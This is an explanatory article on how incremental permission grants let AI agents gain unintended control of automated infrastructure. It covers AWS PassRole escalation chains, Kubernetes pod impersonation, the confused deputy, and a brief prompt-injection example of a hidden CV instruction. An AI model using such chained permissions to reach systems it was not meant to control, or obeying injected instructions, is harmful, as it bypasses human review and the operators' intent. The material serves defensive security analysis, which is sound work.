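# How step-by-step permission changes can cost people control of automated infrastructure

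## Permissions, AI agents and automated infrastructure

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what on a computer system. Early papers on it dealt with several people sharing one machine. Today it also applies to automated infrastructure, meaning computing or physical systems that act on settings and commands without a person performing each step. Examples include a cloud platform that starts and stops its own servers and the cooling plant of a large building.

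Organisations have begun to give AI agents access to such systems. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out with the tools and credentials it has been given. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, says that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access.

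Teams tend to give AI agents access in stages. A team lets an agent read one system, later lets it suggest changes in another, and someone judges each request separately. Several permissions that are each reasonable can together let an agent operate a system that nobody meant it to operate. Understanding how this happens requires a few terms, many of them about fifty years old.

### Principals, permissions and credentials

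A *principal* is any identity that can hold permissions, such as a person, a program or an AI agent. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines it as the entity that receives authorisations and hence as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". Principals provide accountability because a system's logs record which one made each request. If two people share a principal, the logs don't show which of them made a request.

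A *permission* is a recorded rule that lets a principal perform a given operation on a given resource. Permission to read a file does not include permission to write to it. *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the first section of the 1975 paper, illustrates the idea with an airline's booking system. A reservations clerk may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding clerk may also print the full passenger list for his flights. The airline might deliberately withhold that list from reservations clerks so that a police request for it has to go through the right level of management. Withholding a permission can therefore keep a decision in human hands, and anyone who later grants that permission by accident removes the human decision.

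Computer scientists often represent permissions as a table called the access matrix, which Butler Lampson introduced in 1971. Each principal has a row, each resource has a column, and the cell where they meet lists the operations that the principal may perform on the resource. A column shows which principals can access a resource, and a row shows a principal's *direct access*, which is what its own permissions let it do. The matrix describes a single moment and contains no rules about how the cells may change.

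Administrators usually assign *roles* rather than fill in the cells one by one. A role is a named bundle of permissions that a person, program or service can receive or take on.

A *credential* is a key, token or password that a system accepts as proof of a principal's identity or rights. The system records permissions under the principal's name, but a person or program holds the credential, and someone else can copy it.

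Programs also need principals, usually *service accounts*, which are accounts for applications rather than people. In the common arrangement described in Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview*, an administrator attaches a service account to a virtual machine and grants the account roles, such as one for viewing stored files. Every application on that machine can then access whatever the account can access. Applications usually obtain short-lived credentials automatically. They can also sign their requests with a service account key, but Google recommends more secure alternatives where possible.

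A service account is both a principal, because it holds permissions on other things, and a resource, because other principals can hold permissions on it. One such permission lets a user or another service account impersonate it, which means acting as that account and gaining access to everything it can access. Google tells administrators to be careful about letting anyone impersonate a highly privileged account.

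### How a system decides a request

AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes the sequence Amazon's cloud platform follows, which is a fair model of how such systems work. AWS first authenticates the principal, meaning it establishes who is asking, though a few services accept anonymous requests and skip this step. It then uses the details of the request to work out which policies (documents that state permissions) apply. Finally, it evaluates those policies and allows or refuses the request.

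Verifying who made a request does not settle whether to allow it. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for the specific action it requests.

The evaluation itself is a small piece of set arithmetic. It starts from refusal. As AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* explains, a principal may do nothing until some policy explicitly allows it, and a statement that denies an action beats any statement that allows it. Take a principal and a resource in the same account. Let *I* be the actions that policies on the principal allow, *R* the actions that policies on the resource allow, and *D* the actions that either kind of policy denies. The principal may then perform

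(*I* ∪ *R*) \ *D*

so an allowance from either side is enough, unless something denies the action. Administrators can also set a permissions boundary *B*, which acts as a ceiling on the principal's own policies. Those policies then yield only (*I* ∩ *B*) \ *D*: the policy and the boundary must both allow the action.

AWS calls the result of such calculations effective permissions. This is a narrower notion than *effective access*, which means everything a principal can bring about, directly or by causing other systems to act. The calculations cover only one principal making one request, so they leave out what a different system will later do with a file that the principal has just edited.

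Saltzer and Schroeder gave a practical reason for the old rule that systems should refuse access by default. A mistake in a mechanism that grants access tends to lock out someone who should be let in, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a mechanism that lists forbidden things tends to let someone in and may go unnoticed because normal use does not expose it. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted the system to check every access to every object, and they distrusted designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn of a similar problem with AI agents. If a system checks an agent's permissions only once, at start-up, an attacker can exploit an approval that is out of date.

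### Least privilege

*Least privilege* is the rule that a principal should hold only the permissions its task requires. *Basic Principles of Information Protection* applies the rule to programs as well as users, which should each operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It is one of eight design principles that the paper draws from experience, because nobody at the time had a complete method for building large systems without security flaws.

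The main reason given for least privilege in 1975 was that a program with less access does less damage when it accidentally goes wrong. Least privilege also reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact, which makes unintentional or improper use of a privilege less likely. If a question of misuse comes up, investigators have fewer programs to audit. These reasons hold even without an attacker or any bad intention, so they apply to AI agents with little adjustment, whatever one believes an agent "wants".

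Applying the rule is harder than stating it, because somebody has to know what the task requires. For a program with fixed code one can, at least in principle, read off the operations it will perform. An agent picks its operations as it goes. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose "required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". They put this to reviewers as an open question. NIST plans to answer such questions with a practice guide, but the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments. (NCCoE is NIST's applied cybersecurity centre, and "SI", for Super Intelligence, is the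 page's term for AI.)

Teams have to guess how much access an agent will need. If they grant too little, the agent stops halfway through its work and somebody has to grant it more. Any access it doesn't use stays in place, and over the years this adds to *permission sprawl*, the growth of permissions, credentials and connections beyond what current work needs.

### What an AI agent consists of

The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists the parts of an AI agent as a language model, external tools, external data sources, memory, and workflows for planning. The designer sets the conditions that trigger the agent, the privileges it acts with, and its goal, which may be as loose as "minimise downtime for this server". Some agents can also start sub-agents to handle parts of a task.

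The model in an AI agent acts only through a host program, which shows it descriptions of the available tools. The model writes a structured call that specifies a tool and its inputs. The host program executes the call and returns the result to the model, which may use it to choose the next step. This loop can run many times before the agent reports back to anyone. Surapani and colleagues define a tool invocation broadly, as any request from a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, transmit or act on information. They argue that a system should decide on permission at each invocation instead of relying on one broad credential granted at the start.

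Their reason is that the loop separates roles that used to be combined. In a conventional application, a logged-in user clicks a button and the program does the one thing the button is for. With an agent, one party asks for the task, the model chooses the action, the host program holds the credential, and another system receives the request. The receiving system can check the credential, but it usually has no way to check whether the person who gave the agent the task asked for anything like that action.

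Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools are in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, and a rising share are designed to take actions.

### How an agent gets an identity

An agent has to act as some principal, and that choice determines what the agent can access and what the logs record.

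An AI agent can have its own identity. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and entitlements, tied to the user or system that operates it. Microsoft's July 2026 security guidance adds that the identity should have a named human owner and an explicitly stated purpose. Logs can then record the agent's actions under its own identity, and an administrator can switch it off without locking out a colleague.

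A quicker way is to lend the agent a person's credentials. Someone types a password into it, or runs it on a laptop under their own account. The agent then has all of that account's access, which is usually far more than the task needs, and its actions are logged as the person's. NIST objects that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove afterwards who did something, which matters a good deal in banking or health care. With delegation, the agent still acts for a person but doesn't need their password. Standards such as OAuth 2.0 let a program use a token issued for limited purposes instead.

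An agent can also use a shared token, such as a long-lived API key, which is a string that one program presents to another's interface. These keys are often the fastest way to get a prototype running, but they do not prove identity, because any person or program that holds one can use it. NIST notes that they give broad access to a service with no means of narrowing it. They also turn up unprotected in configuration files and logs. Microsoft warns that when several agents share one secret, nobody can hold a particular agent to account, and revoking access becomes slow and incomplete.

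Many deployments combine an agent's own identity with rights delegated by a user. Microsoft reports that teams consistently fail to say clearly whether an agent is acting under one, the other, or both. This tends to become apparent during an incident, when the logs may show which tool ran but not who authorised it.

A clean identity is worth having. It settles which principal acted, and it leaves open how far that principal's actions can reach.

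### An invented example: agent M and the cooling plant

In this invented example, agent M maintains the cooling plant of a data centre. An industrial computer called a controller runs the plant and holds the temperature at a target value, the *setpoint*. The plant's settings are in a repository, a store of files that keeps a history of every edit. *Merging* an edit makes it part of the official version. M has its own identity and shares its credentials with nobody. Between January and June, the organisation makes four changes.

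| Grant | Month | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | January | M may read the plant controller's measurements. |
| G2 | March | M may propose edits to the settings repository. A person merges them. |
| G3 | May | Edits to alert-threshold files merge automatically if tests pass. Those files also hold temperature setpoints. |
| G4 | June | Another team sets up a deployment service, which applies every merged setting to the controller without a human step. |

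Each of these approvals is easy to understand. An agent needs to see a plant's measurements to maintain it. In March, a person must still merge M's proposals into the official settings. Alert thresholds, the values that trigger an alarm, need frequent small corrections, and waiting for a person to merge each one is tedious. After the June change, staff no longer have to copy settings to the controller by hand, and whoever requests the change need not mention M.

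After G4, M can change the plant's temperature. Its only permission on the controller is still the read access it received in January. An administrator who opened the controller's access list in July would find M with read access and the deployment service with write access, and both entries would be correct.

Saltzer and Schroeder had already asked a question of this kind: "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" They pointed out that checking O'Hara's current access to the file is not enough to answer it. You also have to find out whether he can change the rule about who can access the file, whether he can change who may change that rule, and so on. The data centre needed to ask a similar question about M and the temperature, but nobody was responsible for asking it that spring. The team that approved G3 had no deployment service to consider, and the team that built the deployment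 service was thinking about settings, not agents.

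## How access to one system becomes control of another

An accurate access list can still mislead, as the cooling plant's list did about agent M, because it leaves out the effects a principal can cause through other systems. Mark Miller's 2006 thesis, *Robust Composition*, distinguishes *permission*, a direct right to use an object's operations, from *authority*, the ability to cause effects by any route the system's rules allow.

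### Permission and authority

Miller explains the difference with two users, Alice and Bob, and the file that lists the accounts on a Unix computer. Alice has permission to write to the file. Bob doesn't, but he can send messages to Alice, and she writes whatever text he asks for into the file. Bob therefore has authority to write to it. His authority comes partly from the permissions (Alice's right to write, Bob's right to contact her) and partly from Alice's behaviour. If she stops doing this, he loses the authority, even though nobody has changed a permission.

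Direct access is what Miller calls permission, and effective access is what he calls authority. Effective access includes every effect that a principal can produce through the permitted actions of other people and programs. A *control path* is the chain of permitted steps from the principal's action to the effect.

Effective access is much harder to compute than direct access, because it depends on what every person and program along the way will do. Miller therefore proposes calculating sets that are certain to contain it. The simplest method draws an arrow for every permission and follows all the arrows, on the assumption that each program will pass on anything it receives. A tighter method takes into account what some of the programs actually do. Suppose Alice is a program that accepts only a new phone number for Bob's own entry. The tighter method allows for that check, and the simple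 one assumes that Bob can write anything. The sets nest like this:

current permissions ⊆ effective access ⊆ estimate using behaviour ⊆ estimate from arrows alone

If an effect is missing from either estimate, the principal cannot cause it. If it is present, the principal may or may not be able to cause it, so the estimate from arrows alone will reject many harmless arrangements. A check of current permissions is trivial to carry out, but Miller classes it as unsafe because it misses indirect access. Miller defined these terms informally. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, including Miller, proposed formal versions based on a small programming language in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016).

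The distinction also reveals an ambiguity in the rule of least privilege. Miller finds it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder meant least permission or least authority, and he considers the difference enormous. An agent with very few permissions satisfies the first reading, but it can badly violate the second if one of those permissions lets it edit a file that a powerful program takes instructions from.

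Miller counts only the effects that Bob obtains through a system's open and legal rules. Effective access therefore differs from two more familiar security problems. A software vulnerability is an error that lets someone do what the rules forbid, and the supplier can correct the code. A stolen credential lets the wrong party present valid proof of identity, and the owner can replace it. With effective access, the right principal presents its own credential and every system along the path correctly allows the request. There is no faulty code to correct, and a new credential would give the agent the same access, so somebody has to change a permission, a connection or a program's behaviour.

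Most indirect access is deliberate and useful. For example, an employee who files an expense claim causes a payment without having access to the company's bank account. Problems come from indirect access that nobody intended to grant.

### Five ways that access spreads

An agent can control a system by writing something that the system reads and acts on. Settings files are the most obvious example, but shared code works the same way. AWS's Lambda service lets customers run short programs, called functions, without managing a server. Several functions can load the same package of code, called a layer. In *The Dark Side of Flexibility*, a 2026 study of cloud applications, Liu, Yang and colleagues point out that code in a layer runs automatically when a function that uses it starts. Whoever writes the layer therefore controls part of what all those functions do.

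Permission to replace the code of an existing function is more direct. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025), a security vendor's catalogue of such routes, it yields new access only if the function has a role attached and that role allows something the editor's own permissions do not. Something must also run the function. An administrator who checks only the permission to edit code will miss these other conditions.

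Starting a job can have the same result if the job runs under an identity with more permissions than whoever started it. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across a group of machines, runs them in units called pods. Whoever creates a pod can choose the service account, or identity, it runs under. As the consultancy Certitude explains in *Kubernetes RBAC Security Pitfalls*, anyone who can create pods can therefore act as any service account in the same namespace, a subdivision of the system. A team that lets an agent start test jobs may also have given it the access of every service account in the namespace where the jobs run.

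The right to edit permissions effectively includes every permission it can be used to create. Kubernetes normally stops users from creating a role with more rights than they have. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* describes two rights that remove this protection. *Escalate* lets a user write a more powerful role, and *bind* lets a user assign a role whose rights the user doesn't have. The right to approve requests can have the same effect. If a help-desk agent can both file and approve access requests, it can obtain anything the request form offers without a second person taking part.

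Programs that share a credential or a role also share everything it allows. Liu and colleagues examined an application published by AWS for managing deployments, in which six functions used one role. The role allowed all six, whatever their jobs, to take on any other role in the customer's account, including an administrator's. Shared roles also tend to accumulate permissions, because they must cover the needs of every function that uses them. Datadog Security Labs notes that even read-only permission to list Lambda functions often reveals further credentials, which developers have stored in the functions' settings.

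An agent can also gain access through another agent. Suppose a scheduling agent lacks access to payroll records but can send requests to a personnel agent that has it. The scheduling agent's effective access depends on which requests the personnel agent will grant. This is Miller's example of Alice and Bob, except that a language model is in Alice's position. Miller's tighter estimate relies on knowing how the intermediary behaves, and nobody can determine that by reading a language model's code. A cautious administrator would assume that the scheduling agent can obtain anything the personnel agent can.

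### Amazon's PassRole permission

Applications usually need different permissions from the developers who build them. For example, a billing program might have to read customer files every night, even though the developer who maintains it has no reason to read them. AWS lets her attach a separate role for the program to run under, and a permission named PassRole determines which roles she may attach.

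AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles* describes how a developer assigns a role to a Lambda function. The developer asks Lambda to create the function, supplies the code and names a role. AWS checks that she may create functions and that she may pass that particular role, and it refuses the request if either permission is missing. Whenever the function runs, Lambda takes on the role, and the function's requests carry the role's permissions. AWS checks PassRole when someone sets or replaces the role, but not each time the function runs.

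Each permission does little without the other. Suppose an agent that prepares reports asks for them at different times, and role R can read and delete customer files.

| What the reporting agent has | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Permission to create functions | AWS refuses its requests, because a function needs a role and the agent may not pass one. |
| Permission to pass R | It has no job to attach R to. |
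| Both permissions | It can create a function that runs the agent's own code with all of R's permissions. |

With both permissions, the agent can read and delete customer files, even though its own permissions don't include access to them. AWS's documentation warns of a similar case. A user named Alice isn't allowed to perform any action in Amazon's file storage service, but if she can pass another service a role that allows those actions, that service can perform them on her behalf.

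A formula shows what the combination adds. Let *A*(*x*) be the actions that a principal or role *x* allows directly, and *E*(*x*) its effective access. Let *P* be the set of roles that agent *a* may pass, and *S* the set of services in which it may create jobs. Each role *r* also has a trust policy, which lists the services *T*(*r*) that may use it. Then

*E*(*a*) ⊇ *A*(*a*) ∪ ⋃ { *A*(*r*) : *r* ∈ *P* and *T*(*r*) ∩ *S* ≠ ∅ }

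In words, if the agent can pass a role to a service and create a job there, and the service may use that role, the agent gains all the role's actions. This assumes that the agent can influence what the job does and that the job runs. Security Risk Advisors, a consultancy, calls the first condition highly specific to each service. The role and the principal that passes it must normally belong to the same AWS account.

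The usual defence is to make *P* small. AWS advises administrators to name the roles a principal may pass, or limit it to roles under a common path, and to avoid the wildcard that matches every role. The `iam:PassedToService` condition specifies which service may receive the role. For example, an administrator could allow the reporting agent to pass only the `report-job` role, and only to Lambda. That role should allow only what report jobs need, since the agent can use all of its permissions. AWS also recommends a separate role for each use and, where possible, a trust policy that names a single service. It warns against using tags on roles to control who may pass them, because the results are unreliable.

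An older AWS post gives the stricter rule that users without full permissions should be able to pass only roles that grant no more than they already have, so that passing a role doesn't increase their effective access. This rule is hard to follow everywhere because PassRole exists to let programs have different permissions from their developers. A team that makes an exception should at least write down the extra access.

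An agent that can replace an existing function's code can use the role already attached to that function, even if it lacks PassRole permission. AWS observes that most organisations prefer to limit who can modify a function rather than which functions a role can be passed to. The same review should cover permissions to pass roles and permissions to modify functions. These permissions are only part of the problem. Datadog Security Labs listed 65 routes to greater access on AWS in December 2025, including ones in which a principal edits its own permissions or creates a credential for another user.

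PassRole is a permission, not an operation, so AWS's logs contain no entry for its use. Investigators can find the role in the entry for the operation that created or changed the job.

### Risky permissions in 363 applications

In a study presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Liu and colleagues looked for such combinations in real *serverless* applications, where the cloud provider manages the machines and the customer supplies only functions and their permissions. They assumed that an attacker had already taken over one function, through a flaw in it or as a malicious insider, and examined what the attacker could do with the permissions available.

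Their tool first listed every function whose role contained a permission from a published set of dangerous ones. It then searched for three patterns. In the first, the function can obtain administrator access by itself. In the second, it can obtain that access by creating or altering a function that runs under a stronger role. In the third, access can pass from one customer's account to another through shared code, such as a layer.

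The researchers selected the 308 applications in AWS's public repository that defined their own permissions and that customers had deployed more than ten times. Alibaba Cloud's repository was smaller, so they installed all 55 of its applications.

| Provider | Applications examined | Flagged by the tool | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 308 | 26 | 10 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 55 | 2 | 2 |

In one confirmed case involving PassRole, an AWS application for building developer websites contained a function that could create new functions and pass any role to them. Liu and colleagues considered an account that also contained the deployment application with the shared role. Someone who controlled the website function could create a function that used the deployment application's role, and through it gain administrator access. A customer would have created this path just by installing both applications,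 without editing any permissions.

The counts are good evidence that such paths exist in software that customers install, but a poor guide to how common they are. Liu and colleagues had no test set of applications whose paths were already known, so nobody can say how many paths the tool missed or how many of the 16 unconfirmed cases were false alarms. Their AWS selection favoured applications with custom permissions, where such paths are more likely. They also ran all the tests in their own accounts, whereas the outcome in a real account depends on which other roles and functions it contains.

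In six of the twelve confirmed applications, a single function could obtain administrator access directly, without a chain. An ordinary review of that function's role could have caught the problem.

Liu and colleagues conclude that removing unnecessary permissions cannot fundamentally solve the problem, because an attacker can also chain necessary ones. Their cases support a more modest conclusion, since all twelve confirmed applications had a risky permission that covered a whole class of resources, such as every role or every function in the account. The developers may have needed the operation, but they probably did not need it for every resource. Liu and colleagues recommend naming specific resources, which is least privilege applied more strictly.

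Five of the confirmed cases received CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. This makes it harder to distinguish excess access from a vulnerability. When a supplier ships an application with an overly broad role, customers can reasonably treat the role as a defect in the product. But no supplier will issue a correction if a customer's own teams create the same path by combining several grants.

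The study does not cover AI agents, and the attacker it describes must first break into a function. An agent whose job includes editing or running that function already has the same access.

### The confused deputy

A program can also misuse its access on someone else's behalf without anyone taking it over. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. Tymshare later gave the compiler permission to write to files in SYSX so that it could record usage statistics there.

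The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A user who had no right to change the billing file learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the place for his debugging output. Because the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

Hardy says the code for writing debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and that "it became wrong when we added home files license", meaning the compiler's permission to write in SYSX. To notice this in advance, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The obvious repairs didn't work. The compiler could not refuse all writes to SYSX, because some users had a legitimate reason to put output there. Checking for the billing file's name would have left the other sensitive files unprotected.

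Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a given request. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two. Some applications soon needed more than two, and the rules for opening a file grew to contain fourteen "ands" and "ors".

The underlying condition is *ambient authority*, which means a program can use all the access of the identity it runs under without specifying which permission a request relies on. Most computers work this way. The blog Habitat Chronicles (2017) gives the example of saving a file in Microsoft Word. When the user clicks Save, Word asks the operating system to write the file, and the system checks whether the user may write to it. The same check would succeed for any of the user's other files, even if the user didn't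 mean Word to touch them.

AI agents often run with ambient authority, and they also read text from strangers. *Prompt injection* means putting instructions into material that a language model will read, in the hope that the model follows them. The Record, a news outlet, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the system to approve it for interview. If the system does so, the applicant has used the recruiter's access without having any of his own. Anyone who can email a more capable agent may, in effect, be able to do whatever the agent can do.

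*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler received the file name and the program code as separate inputs, and its programmers could at least decide which authority each operation should use. A language model receives its instructions and the applicant's CV as one stream of text. Researchers are training models to give priority to genuine instructions, but the NCSC points out that these methods impose a distinction that the technology doesn't inherently make. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the agency advises reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack. A language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

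### What capabilities can prevent

Hardy's remedy was to control access with *capabilities*. A capability is a reference that identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it, and that a program cannot forge. Under this design, Tymshare would have given the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would have supplied another for the debugging output. The user could not have supplied one for the billing file because he didn't have one.

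Ordinary operating systems can do something similar. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* describe a launcher program that opens the debugging file and hands the compiler the open file instead of its name. Similarly, a user who wants an agent to summarise a contract could give it access to that one document, and the agent's requests for any other document would fail. Semgrep, a security vendor, recommends capabilities for AI agents for this reason in its post *Security Like It's 1977* (2026).

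Capabilities do not prevent every confused deputy attack. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* presents what Rajani, Garg and Rezk believe is the first formal definition of a program free of such attacks. By that definition, capabilities stop many attacks in which the attacker explicitly designates the object, as the Tymshare user did, but fail against some in which the designation is implicit. For example, if a program has capabilities for ten of its own files and uses a number sent by a stranger to pick which one to overwrite, the stranger chooses the file without ever handling a capability.

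Rajani and colleagues found restrictions on programs that let capabilities prevent all confused-deputy attacks, but these restrictions make their programming language useless for almost all practical purposes. They proved that *provenance tracking*, which records where each value came from, gives the same guarantee with fewer restrictions.

With a language model, designation is usually implicit. A malicious email influences which capabilities the agent uses, without giving it new ones. Any word of the model's output may depend on any word of its input, so provenance is hard to track through the model. Capabilities therefore limit the harm from a confused agent more reliably than they prevent the confusion. For example, an agent that can access only one contract can still damage that contract, but it cannot access the payroll.

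Capabilities are also difficult to adopt. Hardy, whose company sold a capability-based operating system, reported that some systems which added capabilities to traditional mechanisms "suffered more from the combined disadvantages than benefitted from the combined advantages". He thought capabilities had to be the foundation of a system. Organisations that give agents access to an existing cloud platform are building on roles and access lists instead.

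## Why separately safe permissions can be unsafe together

Agent M gained control of the cooling plant's temperature through several grants, each of them reasonable. The argument that careful reviewers can still end up with a dangerous result has three premises:

1. Someone reviewed each grant and found it safe.
2. That person judged safety against the grants they could see.
3. Some outcomes need several grants at once.

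It follows that a set of approved grants can permit an outcome that no reviewer approved.

The third premise is easy to support. AWS's PassRole permission, for instance, gives an agent no new access until the agent can also influence a job that uses the role. The argument depends mostly on the second premise. An organisation can review changes one at a time, provided that each reviewer works out everything the new grant and all those already in force would allow together. If the organisation starts from a safe position and each reviewer confirms that the enlarged set is safe, the final set will be safe too, however many grants it contains.

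That condition is hard to meet. Whoever approved the deployment service in June would have needed to know that M could propose edits, that some edits merged automatically, and that the affected files held temperature setpoints. Those facts came from decisions in March and May about a different part of the system.

### Calculating what a set of grants allows

A program can do this work if someone first writes down how permissions combine. Each rule has the form "if all of these hold, then that holds". The program starts with a set of grants *A*, finds every rule whose conditions are met, adds the results to the set, and repeats until no rule adds anything new. The final set is the *closure* of *A*, written cl(*A*). It contains every capability that follows from *A*. In symbols,

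*C*₀ = *A*

*C*ᵢ₊₁ = *C*ᵢ ∪ { *t* : there is a rule *S* → *t* with *S* ⊆ *C*ᵢ }

where *S* is the set of conditions in a rule and *t* is its result. The process must stop, because there are finitely many capabilities and none ever leaves the set.

For the cooling plant, let *E* mean that M can change a setpoint in the official settings without a person's approval. Let *T* mean that M can change the plant's temperature without a person's approval. Two rules describe how the grants combine:

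- G2 and G3 → *E*
- *E* and G4 → *T*

With all four grants in force, the first round adds *E*, because M can propose an edit to an alert-threshold file and the edit merges automatically. The second round adds *T*, because the deployment service applies the merged setting to the controller. A third round adds nothing. G1 appears in neither rule, so G2, G3 and G4 are enough to produce *T*.

No two of them are enough:

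| Grants in force | What the rules add | Why M can't change the temperature alone |
|---|---|---|
| G2 and G3 | *E* | Staff still copy settings to the controller by hand. |
| G2 and G4 | Nothing | A person still merges M's edits. |
| G3 and G4 | Nothing | M can't propose an edit. |

Adding G1 to any of these pairs changes nothing. A reviewer who tested every pair of grants would therefore have found no problem. Testing every group of three would have worked here, but that method can fail when a rule has four conditions. A single closure calculation on all the grants in force shows whether they permit *T*, so nobody needs to test the groups separately.

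The answer depends on the rules being accurate and complete. These two rules are sufficient only if whoever merges M's proposals reads the proposals first. If that person approves everything, the organisation should add the rule "G2 and G4 → *T*", under which two grants are enough for *T*. A reviewer who didn't know that the alert-threshold files held setpoints would have left out the first rule, and the calculation would have wrongly classed the plant as safe.

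The order of the grants does not affect the closure. G4 completed the path only because it came last, and if the other team had built its deployment service in January, the closure in June would have been the same. Withdrawing any one of G2, G3 and G4 would remove M's control.

### Safe sets and unsafe unions

Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, studies this calculation for AI agents in general, building on an earlier paper of March 2026. Let *F* be a set of forbidden capabilities. A set of capabilities *A* is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden:

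cl(*A*) ∩ *F* = ∅

The main theorem is that safe sets are not closed under union, meaning that *A* and *B* can each be safe when *A* ∪ *B* is not. The proof is an example in which two harmless capabilities, *u*₁ and *u*₂, together yield a forbidden one, *f*. The sets {*u*₁} and {*u*₂} are each safe, but their union is unsafe. Similarly, in the cooling plant, {G2, G3} and {G4} are each safe, but {G2, G3, G4} is not.

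The theorem also applies to agents. If one agent holds *u*₁ and another holds *u*₂, each passes a check of its own capabilities, but together they may be able to reach *f*. Whether they can depends on how the agents influence each other, which the rules have to describe.

Removing capabilities from a safe set always leaves a safe set, because removal can't add anything to the closure. A *minimal unsafe set* is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one of its members is removed. A collection of grants is unsafe exactly when it contains at least one minimal unsafe set, so a list of these sets is enough to identify every unsafe collection. The cooling plant has one minimal unsafe set of grants, {G2, G3, G4}. In a plant with several, an administrator would have to withdraw at least one grant from each to make the remaining grants safe.

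Computing a closure is fast. With *n* capabilities, *m* rules and at most *k* conditions per rule, it takes time proportional to *n* + *mk*, roughly the time needed to read the rules. But Spera claims that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is *coNP-complete*. No efficient solution is known for coNP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

This claim conflicts with the definition. Checking a set of ten grants takes eleven fast calculations. The first computes the closure of the whole set to confirm that it is unsafe, and the other ten each leave out a different grant to confirm that the remaining nine are safe. If the problem were also coNP-complete, this method would prove that P equals NP, which is still an open question.

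There can be too many minimal unsafe sets to list. Suppose a forbidden outcome needs ten intermediate steps, and either of two grants is enough for each step. Twenty-one rules describe this system, but it has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, minimal unsafe sets of grants.

The earlier paper also claims that capabilities have diminishing returns, meaning that a capability adds no more to a large set than to a small one. The example that proves the main theorem refutes this, because *u*₂ adds only itself to an empty set but adds both itself and *f* to {*u*₁}. The performance guarantee for the paper's method of choosing which capabilities to acquire relies on this claim, so that guarantee fails too. The theorem about unions is unaffected, and its proof can be checked in a minute.

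### How much of this is new

Logicians call rules of this form Horn clauses. Spera shows that computing a closure is the same as running a program in a simple fragment of Datalog, a language for querying databases. He acknowledges that the link between such rules and Horn clauses is long established, and claims only the exact equivalence and its consequences as new. Database researchers have spent decades making these calculations efficient, which helps anyone who wants to use them.

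Security researchers also studied unsafe combinations long before AI agents. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) is about networks of computers, each accredited for the data it handles. One computer might be trusted to keep top-secret data from people cleared only for secret data, and another to keep secret data from the public. If the two are connected, an attacker who defeats both can pass top-secret data to the public without having to defeat a computer rated strong enough to keep top-secret data from the public.

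The comparison with ordinary graphs in Spera's earlier paper is weaker than it first appears. Each arrow in such a graph leads from one capability to another, so anything reachable from a combined set is reachable from a single member of it. The unsafe-union problem can't arise there, and a tool that only follows arrows will miss the cooling-plant path. But a tool's designer could add a point that stands for "G2 and G3 together" and treat it as reached only when both are present. Spera acknowledges this, then excludes such points by definition on the grounds that they are not genuine capabilities of the system. A buyer of security software should therefore ask whether a tool can represent combined conditions, since tools with and without this ability can both produce output that looks like a graph.

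The earlier paper also measured how often agents' tasks have steps that depend on several capabilities at once. Of 900 *trajectories*, or records of the steps in a task, from two public benchmarks, 42.6% had such steps (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench, a collection of tasks that use several online services, and 36.5% in TaskBench, whose labels show which tools depend on which.

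A program inferred the dependencies for ToolBench. Two people labelled a tenth of its trajectories by hand and agreed substantially with each other, but the confidence interval accounts only for sample size, not for errors in the labels. The paper describes a test on four benchmarks, but the results for two of them are still marked as pending.

These figures make it plausible that combined conditions are common in agents' work. They don't show how often permissions combine dangerously, because the benchmarks record tasks, such as a booking that needs both a flight search and a hotel search, and most such combinations are harmless. According to the earlier paper, one team processed both benchmarks with the same annotation method. That is a reason to wait for independent replication of the measurements, but it doesn't affect the proof, which anyone can check.

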